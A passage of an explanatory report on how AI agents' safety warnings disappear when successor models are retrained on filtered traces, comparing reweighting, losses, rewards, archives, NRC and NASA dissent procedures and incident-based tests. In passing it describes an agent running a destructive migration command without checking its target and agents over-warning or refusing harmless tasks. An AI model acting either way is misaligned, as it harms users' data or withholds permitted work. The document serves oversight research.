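Weighting cannot restore a lost record. In the variant where half of the warnings were escalations that never passed, the escalations had zero chance of surviving, so their weight, one divided by that chance, is undefined. Doubling the weight of the 80 surviving reports would still return warnings to 2% of the data, but all of those warnings would be reports.

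Weights also correct only the average across many possible collections. If a single record describes the mislabelled settings file and has a 50% chance of surviving, it counts double when it survives. Its average weight is then one, but the developer trains on only one collection, which has a 50% chance of lacking the record.

### What a large weight costs

Large weights make training depend on a few records. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average:

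effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If 980 ordinary records each have a weight of 1 and 20 warnings each have a weight of 50, the weights sum to 1,980 and their squares sum to 50,980. The 1,000 records then carry about as much information as 77 equally weighted ones.

| Weight of each warning | Warnings' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
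| 1 | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 982 |
| 5 | 9.3% | 788 |
| 10 | 16.9% | 467 |
| 50 | 50.5% | 77 |

The formula applies to averages of records that vary about equally, so it is only a rough guide to training a neural network. A model can still learn ordinary skills from the 980 ordinary records. But at a weight of 50, one mistaken warning has as much influence as 50 ordinary records, and the model still has only 20 warnings to learn from.

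### Quotas, repetition and new samples

A quota fixes each record type's share of the training set. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats selecting data as an extreme form of weighting, in which a discarded example has a weight of zero. If 20 of 10,000 traces are warnings, a developer could raise their share from 0.2% to 2% by discarding about 9,000 other traces, repeating each warning about ten times, or collecting more warnings.

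*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) tested several ways to rebalance the data when models that handle images and text train on their own answers. With one model, repeating examples cut the most common group from 51.1% of the data to 24.8% and raised the rarest from 1.5% to 6.6%, but it added no new examples.

*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) instead had language models make more attempts at hard problems. Ordinary self-training, with eight attempts per problem, brought only small gains on new datasets and sometimes made models worse on familiar ones. Extra attempts at hard problems improved results, and rebalancing toward them reversed the decline in one model. Guiding the model worked better than extra attempts alone and needed fewer attempts.

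The equivalent for warnings would be to rerun an agent many times in situations that call for a warning. This can recover a type of warning the filter removed, as long as the model still produces it occasionally. Rerunning the agent requires a copy of the environment, as replaying a near miss does.

Repeating data takes fewer resources, but its benefits don't last. *XDoGE* (2025) continued training a language model on several Iberian languages and English, using tuned weights that favored some of the smaller languages. Repetition contributed to the gains at first, but performance later declined. The decline was slight with the tuned weights and began after 60,000 to 80,000 training steps, whereas equal weights for every language led to a larger decline that began after 40,000 to 60,000.

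Repeating a warning also teaches the model mostly about that one incident, as Wei and colleagues' results with repeated test questions suggested. A developer could have a model reword each copy, but paraphrases often change how certain a statement sounds.

### Loss functions that depend on confidence

A developer can use a loss function that gives more weight to tokens the model rates as improbable, without having to identify warnings. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) proposed a truncated version that ignores any token whose probability exceeds a threshold, set at 0.9 in their main tests. They had noticed that a model is more confident about text it wrote itself, so ignoring high-probability tokens reduces how much it learns from its own output.

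The researchers tested the method on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier data, and they added a new portion of human text. They counted a model as failed when it scored below 75% on questions about the original text, where guessing would score 50%. With ordinary cross-entropy, the Llama model failed between the first and second regeneration. With the truncated loss, it lasted about 2.3 times as long, although the paper's conclusion gives 1.7. After five rounds on a mixed dataset, the truncated loss raised the average test score from 52.9% to 55.5% for Llama and from 50.0% to 50.8% for Gemma.

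This loss might preserve warnings without preserving how often they are due. Suppose a model can end a certain kind of run with or without a warning, and 2% of the training examples include one. Ordinary cross-entropy would bring the model's own rate to 2%. With a threshold of 0.9, training ignores the examples without a warning as long as the model gives that ending a probability above 90%. Only the examples with warnings then affect the model, and they raise its warning rate to about 10%. Any rate below 10% would rise to about the same level, whether or not the extra warnings were justified. The loss would also make other rare endings, including mistakes, more common. Shabgahi and colleagues similarly found in a simulation that too low a threshold could make the spread of the data grow without limit.

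Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), another loss function, does the opposite. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, so improbable tokens count less. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually concentrates all the probability on the most common continuation. If agents reported the problem in 60% of otherwise identical near misses, prolonged training with DFT would push that rate towards 100%, whereas a rate of 40% would fall towards zero.

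Developers still have reasons to use such losses. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which introduced DFT, found that the tokens DFT left with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the". Suppressing those seems harmless. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) objects that DFT suppresses improbable tokens whether they are stylistic noise or dense biomedical content. DFT could also suppress an unusual but accurate sentence about a database address.

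Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared loss functions on eight models and 27 benchmarks in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. Losses that give less weight to improbable tokens consistently did better where the model was already strong, while cross-entropy did better where it was weak. As agents improve, their developers may therefore have more reason to choose losses that give little weight to rare content. But none of these studies measured warnings.

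### Rewards for rare answers that are correct

In reinforcement learning, a developer can limit the reward for rarity to correct answers. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer could check. They used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs. The trained model solved more problems than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had hundreds.

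He and colleagues changed the reward to

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G),

where R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the number of attempts, and the rank is higher for less probable attempts. A correct proof earns about 0.75 if it was the most probable attempt and about 1 if it was the least probable. During training, the standard version solved 7,860 of 9,600 problems and the new one 8,023, though the new version also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The cost was a slightly lower success rate when the model had only one or two attempts.

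In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) group correct answers by method and give each group of n answers total credit proportional to n^(1 − α). Standard GRPO is the case α = 0, while α = 1 gives every group equal credit. They used α = 0.8. If four of 64 successful runs contained warnings, this rule would raise the warnings' share of the credit from 6% to 37%, but their limits on individual multipliers would reduce that to about 18%. The method improved results on competition mathematics, mainly when the model had many attempts, and added about 6% to training time. It groups answers by mathematical notation and phrases such as "Case 1", so a developer would need a different way to group warnings.

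Both methods reward only answers that pass the verifier, so an answer isn't rewarded just for being unusual. But an escalation that leaves the task unfinished still gets no reward. And when most agents report a type of near miss, the rare successful run is one that doesn't report it, so that run would get the bonus for rarity.

In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the developer name the behaviours that should vary. In a simulated household, they rewarded agents for visiting different places from those visited in other attempts at the same task. The average difference between successful runs rose from 0.086 to 0.132, while the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Rewarding different types of action lowered the success rate to 86.8%. After a disruption, the varied agents succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often.

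A developer could include checking the database address among these behaviours. But the bonus goes to runs that differ from the others, so if nine runs out of ten included the check, the one without it would get the largest bonus.

### Keeping sound steps from failed runs

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* offers a way to keep a useful escalation from a failed run in the training data. A critic model labels each step of the run as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training excludes the harmful steps from the loss but keeps them as context for later steps, so the model can learn how an agent responded to a mistake without learning to make it.

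The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 successful runs, with or without 5,000 failed ones. They tested each version seven times on real software problems.

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All runs, every step | 28.5% |
| All runs, without harmful steps in failed runs | 32.2% |
| All runs, without harmful steps in any run | 29.4% |

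The gain over using only successful runs was 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The critic cost $660 for 5,000 runs. Keeping warnings from failed runs might therefore be affordable and need not reduce performance.

The critic was often wrong, though. It agreed with human labels on 58.6% of 444 steps and found only 28% of the harmful ones. It was also instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path, which seldom includes a warning. The critic would probably call a warning unnecessary, and this method keeps unnecessary steps. But if the critic treated a pause to ask the database's owner as a harmful detour, training would ignore that step.

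The migration trace raises a different problem because the run succeeded. Ideally, a developer would remove the reckless command from training and keep the report that followed. The best version in the table trains on every step of a successful run, so it would reinforce both. Also removing harmful steps from successful runs gave a worse result, possibly because the critic mistakenly removed useful training data. A critic with a narrower task, such as finding destructive commands that an agent ran without checking their target, might do better.

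### Selecting runs with two graders

A single reward tends to drive out everything that scores below the maximum, as Ferbach and colleagues proved. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that alternating between two rewards can prevent this. To choose each training example, they use the first reward with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. When there are many candidates to choose from, the next model's probability for an output x is

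p(t + 1)(x) = p(t)(x) × [q · e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂],

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂).

Their proof that both kinds of output survive requires several conditions. The best outputs under one reward must not overlap with the best under the other, and the first model must already produce some of each. All other outputs must lose probability in every round. Each reward must also favour its own outputs strongly enough over the other's. Falahati and colleagues call a failure of this last kind leakage, and write κ₁ for how strongly the first reward favours the other's outputs relative to its own. In the long run, the share of outputs that suit the first reward then lies between

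(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂).

With q at 10% and both leakage factors at 5%, the share would end up between 5.3% and 10.5%. If κ₁ were 10% or more, the proof would no longer rule out complete loss.

In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was retrained for 30 rounds on outputs chosen for helpfulness, safety or both. Selecting for only one made the other worse. Alternating equally between the two kept both at competitive levels and preserved more varied wording. Unequal splits did less well in image experiments by the same researchers. With a 90/10 split between two classes, the entropy of the generated classes was 0.010, compared with about 0.33 if the minority class had kept a 10% share. A minority reward can therefore lose nearly all its influence in practice.

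A developer could use one grader for task success and another for justified warnings, with each used to select a fixed share of the runs used for training. Nobody seems to have tested this. It should work most easily for near-miss reports in closing messages, because one run can score well with both graders. If reports don't affect the task grader's scores but raise the other grader's, reporting should spread until nearly every near miss has a report.

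Escalations are harder to preserve because an agent that stops to ask usually hasn't finished the task. If the warning grader chose 10% of the runs in such situations, the theory suggests that agents would end up escalating about 10% of the time and carrying on the rest of the time, even when that is dangerous. Where escalation is clearly right, the developer should instead change the task grader so that it no longer rewards finishing.

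### Whether weights keep their effect

Weights applied to the loss may stop working if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weighting had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the ordinary networks made much the same predictions regardless of the weighting.

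This happens because a large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, so it no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a theoretical account in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network weights restored some of the effect of weighting the loss. Removing examples of one class also changed the predictions, even though weighting the loss did not. Dropping some routine traces might therefore have a more lasting effect than weighting warnings, but it would discard examples that help a model learn when not to warn.

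Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as a model becomes more confident in a correct answer. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of confidence, and proved that weights keep their effect with it in simple linear models. In tests with neural networks, it improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. However, the required weights can be large. For classes in a ratio of ten to one, they used a weight of 500 to 2,000 in their proof, while inverse-probability weighting would use ten.

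Language models may be less affected because developers usually make only a few passes through the fine-tuning data. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model that developers normally fine-tuned for three or four passes, and the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Agents' traces also often show different responses to similar situations, and a model can reproduce them all only by memorizing the details of each trace. Heavy repetition makes memorization more likely. A warning copied 50 times appears 150 times over three passes, and once the model has memorized it, more copies will probably add little.

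### When weighting amplifies false alarms

Weighting by rarity amplifies false alarms along with justified warnings. Suppose 333 of 10,000 runs involve a near miss, and agents report 60% of them but also warn needlessly in 0.5% of the other runs. If the developer gives every warning a weight of five and the successor copies the weighted frequencies, the numbers change as follows.

| | No extra weight | Weight of five |
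|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | 200 | 294 |
| Near misses not reported | 133 | 39 |
| False alarms | 48 | 237 |
| Share of warnings that are justified | 81% | 55% |

The successor reports 94 more near misses but raises 189 more false alarms, or about two for every additional near miss. This could be worthwhile for a script that might erase customer records, but probably not for one that renames temporary files.

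If nearly half of an agent's warnings are false, its users may start to ignore even the justified ones. They might then overrule more warnings and abandon more of the runs that contain them, which would lower those runs' pass rate. Inverse-probability weighting would then give warnings even more weight and cause more false alarms. It corrects for how often warnings survive, whatever the reason, so a developer also has to check whether the warnings were justified. Even justified caution can spread too far, as when an agent with refusals in its memory also refused harmless tasks.

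### A worked rule for a 2 percent category

Before setting weights, a developer has to count each kind of warning in the unfiltered collection and measure how often it passes the filter. Reviewers then have to judge which of the surviving warnings were justified, without relying on how the runs ended. The invented figures below split the 200 warnings among 10,000 traces into three kinds, with the same overall pass rate of 40%. Other traces pass at 80%, so each kind's weight is 80% divided by its pass rate.

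| Kind of warning | Before filter | Pass rate | After filter | Weight | Justified | Justified × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | 100 | 64% | 64 | 1.25 | 48 | 60 |
| Objections | 60 | 20% | 12 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Escalations | 40 | 10% | 4 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 40% | 80 | | 57 | 108 |

Without the review, these weights would bring warnings back to 2% of the data. If the developer removes the 23 unjustified warnings, the rest make up about 1.4%. That is the better target because justified warnings made up roughly that share before filtering. Raising them to 2% would make agents warn more often than they did before.

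Weighting barely reduces the effective sample size of the whole training set, which is about 7,700 for 7,897 records. However, the 57 warnings count as only about 32 equally weighted ones, mainly because three escalations each have a weight of eight. That weight is also very uncertain because only four of 40 escalations passed. The true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, which would put the weight between about 3 and 29.

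Recovering escalations from the failed runs would be better than using such a weight. If three-quarters of all 40 escalations were justified, step-level filtering could supply up to 30 instead of three, and each would need a weight of only 0.8. The effective number of warnings would rise from 32 to about 61. The developer would first have to measure how often the critic wrongly marks a justified escalation as harmful.

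Any weight above these values needs a separate reason, such as evidence that the successor still fails to detect dangerous near misses. The developer would then have to measure missed warnings and false alarms at several weights, and decide how many false alarms to accept for one additional report.

The developer also has to repeat these measurements every round, because the error from an outdated weight compounds, as a filter's bias does. Suppose the developer gives traces with warnings a weight of two because the grader passes 40% of them and 80% of the rest. A later grader passes 60% of traces with warnings and still passes 80% of the rest. If the weight stays at two, the odds of a warning rise by half every round, and after five rounds the share of traces with warnings grows from 2% to about 13%.

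## Keeping warnings outside the model and testing whether successors still heed them

Weighting can strengthen a model's general habit of warning, but it is a clumsy way to preserve a single fact, such as that one settings file is mislabelled. A developer can also keep warnings outside the model's weights. An archive of unedited traces preserves the evidence, and notes that agents consult while working preserve the advice. A test built from the incident checks whether each later model still responds as the developer wants. These records and tests help only if somebody acts on them. Institutions that handle human warnings have faced the same problem for decades.

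### Archives and who reads them

In the migration case, an archive would hold the whole trace, including the wrong address and the locked table that prevented the damage. Anyone investigating a later failure could find details there that compaction had dropped. But the archive helps only if someone reads it. If a developer had a million traces per round and 2% contained warnings, reading those 20,000 warnings at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

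The US Aviation Safety Reporting System handles a similar number of reports, roughly 100,000 a year. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

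NASA has run the system since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines. Pilots, controllers and others report voluntarily and confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. Under certain conditions, the regulator also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA's analysts screen the reports, alert people who can fix urgent hazards, and remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

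People who file a report get a receipt but no ruling on what they reported. NASA cannot order a fix, and the report is not attached to any particular decision. NASA also cautions that the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The number of warnings in agents' logs is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

Removing names and dates makes people more willing to report. But redacting an agent's trace in the same way could remove the database address, the most useful part of the warning. A developer would probably need an unedited copy that few people can open and a redacted one for wider study. Privacy rules or customers' contracts might still require the developer to delete the unedited copy.

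### Dissent that somebody has to answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, handles far fewer records and gives each one much more attention. Its employees can file a *non-concurrence* if they disagree with a draft, or a *differing professional opinion* if they disagree with a position the agency has adopted.

Most disagreements never get that far. Under a directive from the NRC (2023), employees should talk to managers first, and nobody has to keep written records of those conversations. An employee who still disagrees fills in a form describing the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. A panel then reviews the case, normally with three members, including one from the employee's suggestions if there are any. The panel must first summarize the issues in writing and seek the employee's agreement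 to the summary, which makes the objection less likely to change meaning as others retell it.

The panel only gives advice. A senior manager makes the decision and must explain it in enough detail for an independent reader to understand the reasons. Employees can appeal, but they have to carry out the final decision even if they still disagree. The case file must accompany any related document sent to the commissioners, but the manager who signs the document can choose whether to mention the dissent. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

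An earlier NRC directive (2020) similarly requires non-concurrence forms to accompany the document. It also tells managers not to hold the objector accountable for delays in issuing the document. An outcome filter, by contrast, penalizes an agent for such a delay when it rejects the agent's run because the owner took a day to answer an escalation.

In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence over how inspectors screen their findings. The commissioners approved revised screening criteria, apparently the ones in dispute, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Including the dissent in the proposal brought it to the commissioners' attention but seems not to have persuaded them. Inspectors will now document fewer findings of very low safety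 significance, which saves effort but leaves fewer minor records in which somebody might later notice a pattern.

Stored dissents can still be useful after they fail to change a decision. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current reforms, along with management's responses. They could ask for these documents by name because the agency keeps them as formal records.

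NASA has a comparable process for its projects. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. Technical authorities, who oversee engineering, safety or health, guide the dissent through the process. It can go as high as the head of the agency. Under an older version described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter had to ask for the disagreement to go on record. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* adds that, when appropriate, a representative of each view approved a memo for the next level of management. Such a memo would make it harder for managers to pass on a recommendation without the dissent, as they did before the *Challenger* launch.

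### Whether these procedures work

Evidence about results is thin and comes mostly from surveys. An assessment by the NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. The agency surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey did not include anyone who had left, perhaps in frustration. Across the agency, 15% of employees were unwilling to use the process. About 18% worried that using it could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure whether it would.

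People who had filed non-concurrences were less positive. Only 32% felt the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Many also believed objecting had harmed them.

A later internal study, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that perceived reprisals might discourage employees from speaking up, but did not establish that reprisals were pervasive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that every respondent to a 2016 survey who had filed a differing professional opinion described negative consequences. The NRC redacted the number of these respondents because there were so few, and there may have been only one.

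None of these surveys shows whether dissent improved decisions. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's procedures and checked them against the agency's tracking systems. The data confirmed complaints about slowness but could not test the other concerns. Harrison also concluded that the number of filings does not measure effectiveness, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration measured the performance of their own procedures only with survey questions.

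In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Managers now rank each case by its importance for safety and avoid repeating work on issues the agency has already addressed. Employees use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, and the official in charge said many cases had little safety significance. A faster answer is more useful if the initial ranking is right. The rule about repeated issues would suit agents' objections better than their near-miss reports, because a repeated objection may add nothing new, while a second near miss shows that the hazard is still there.

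Agents give too many warnings for a panel to review each one. A developer could instead screen near-miss reports the way NASA does and require a written answer only for objections and escalations about serious or irreversible actions. Someone other than the person whose plan the agent questioned should write the answer, and it should stay linked to the resulting code change. A later reviewer could then see what the agent said and why somebody overruled it.

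### Notes that agents consult while they work

A store contains short notes, which the software around an agent adds to the agent's context when they seem relevant. After the migration, a note might say that this project's settings file labels the live database as the test one. The note can help any model that uses the store, with no retraining needed, but someone has to write it and then delete it once the company corrects the file.

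The software also has to find the note, and the agent has to act on it. If the software retrieves the note in 90% of relevant runs and the agent acts on it in 80% of those, the note works in 72% of relevant runs. A search for notes about migrations might miss it when the agent runs a clean-up script that uses the same settings file. A comment inside the settings file would be harder to miss, much as an NRC case file accompanies the document it concerns. An automatic check of the database address would not depend on the agent reading anything.

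These fixes assume the company controls the settings file. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation loses the power to act alone when its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. If a supplier owns the file, the company can warn its own agents, but only the supplier can correct the address.

A store of warnings can also hide that models are becoming less likely to warn on their own. Suppose one model reports 60% of near misses without notes and its successor reports only 30%, but with notes both report 90% of the hazards already in the store. The company would see no decline until its agents met a new hazard. It should test each model with the store switched off as well as on. If it trains the successor on runs that used the notes, it should also check whether the successor has learned to spot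 a wrong address or only to repeat a note.

### Turning a near miss into a test

A test can preserve a record of the expected response to an incident even if every report of the incident disappears from the training data. The developer recreates the situation and checks whether each new model still responds well. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that could do much of this, although it was designed to compare coding agents, not to test warnings.

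They began with 20,000 anonymized traces from June and July 2026 and identified 14,603 as related to code. They selected 129 tasks from these. For each, AI agents recovered the user's request, restored the files to their state before the session and rebuilt the software environment. Where the trace did not show a file's contents, the agents inferred them or looked for them in verified public sources.

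To check the reconstruction, the researchers replayed the original tool calls and had a model compare each result with the recorded one. The replay score is the average of these comparisons, where 1 means all the results match. If some did not match, agents repaired the environment and tried again, and people checked the final version. On a calibration set, the mean replay score was 0.9175, and reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed workspaces.

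A developer would have to change this method in several ways to test warnings. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that reflect ordinary use, which would seldom include rare incidents. If an incident type occurs once in 1,000 traces, a random set of 129 traces has only about a 12% chance of containing it. A test set for warnings should include tasks chosen because they contained near misses.

The average replay score could also hide the fact that the hazard is missing. If the rebuilt environment matches 49 of a trace's 50 tool calls but not the one that hit the locked table, it could score 0.98 even though the near miss has disappeared. An agent that infers the contents of missing files might even correct the misleading label. The developer therefore has to check separately that the settings file is still wrong and that the dangerous command would reach a harmless copy of the live database.

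Shi and colleagues score the finished product on 11 aspects of accuracy, code quality and user experience. For the migration, a grader should also read the agent's messages and record which of four things it did: reported the wrong address before running the script, reported it only afterwards, corrected it silently, or neither corrected nor mentioned it.

Training on the test would spoil it, because a model could learn the answer to one scenario without getting better at noticing wrong addresses. Feedback from a test can still be useful. When Shi and colleagues gave models instructions based on weaknesses in the models' work, scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points across 19 combinations of model and agent software. But an answer revised after feedback no longer shows what the model would have done unprompted.

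Retraining on traces can easily leak test answers into the training data, because every test run produces a trace. The developer has to mark those traces and exclude them from the next training set, along with notes and discussions that reveal the answers. Changing the database names and addresses in each version of the test would help expose a leak, since a model that had memorized the original warning might name the wrong database. Training on some incidents and testing on entirely different ones is also safer.

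### A measurement across several rounds

To find out whether warnings disappear faster than other rare content, a developer could test the first model and each successor on four kinds of situation.

| Situation | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A file labels the live database as the test one | Report the wrong label |
| Rare skill | A task needs an unusual database command | Use the command correctly |
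| Messy task without a hazard | Several commands fail, but the address is right | Recover and finish |
| Harmless look-alike | A test database has "live" in its name | Continue without a warning |

The near misses and the two kinds of control, messy tasks and look-alikes, should start with similar success rates and be equally rare in the first training set. The messy tasks help show whether the model is losing its ability to handle difficult runs in general. The look-alikes detect over-warning, because a model that warned before every migration would score perfectly on the near misses alone.

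A warning should count only if it identifies the wrong label, gives the evidence and explains what could happen. The grader should separately record whether a message merely sounds like a warning, since a model can keep the form of a warning after losing its content. The developer should keep the grader and agent software the same in every round. Rerunning the first model alongside each successor would help detect accidental changes in the test.

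The number of cases needed depends on the difference the developer wants to detect. With a 5% two-sided test and 80% power, there is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the chosen difference if it is real. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of cases per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 2% and 1%, this gives

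7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

| Comparison | Cases per model |
|---|---|
| Warnings in ordinary runs, 2% against 1% | about 2,300 |
| Reports in near misses, 60% against 30% | about 40 |
| Reports in near misses, 60% against 54% | about 1,060 |
| Reports in near misses, 60% against 35% | about 60 |
| False alarms on look-alikes, 0.5% against 1% | about 4,700 |

The top two rows can describe the same change. If one run in 30 contains a near miss, as in the filtering example, a drop in the reporting rate from 60% to 30% lowers the share of runs with warnings from 2% to 1%. Testing only on near misses makes the decline much easier to detect, but tests for rare false alarms still require thousands of look-alikes.

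The next two rows use the earlier example of compounding losses, in which reporting falls from 60% to 54% after one round and to about 35% after five. They show why the developer should compare each successor with the first model as well as its predecessor. With 100 cases per model, a developer who compared only consecutive models could miss every step of a large decline.

Testing the central hypothesis takes more cases, because the developer has to compare two declines. Suppose reporting falls from 60% to 40%, while success on the rare skill falls from 60% to 50%. Detecting the fall in reporting alone would take about 95 cases per model. Showing that reporting fell proportionally more than the skill did would take about 600 near misses and 600 skill tasks per model.

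All these figures assume independent cases, but variants of one incident are likely to produce similar results. If the correlation between results for the same incident were 0.05, 2,300 cases made up of 100 variants each of 23 incidents would provide about as much information as 390 independent cases. Adding incidents would therefore help more than adding variants. Testing both models on the same cases would recover some of the lost precision.

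Before testing a successor, the developer should decide how large a decline in heeding warnings would delay its release and who could approve an exception. As with the NRC's formal dissents, that person should have to give written reasons and keep them with the release decision.
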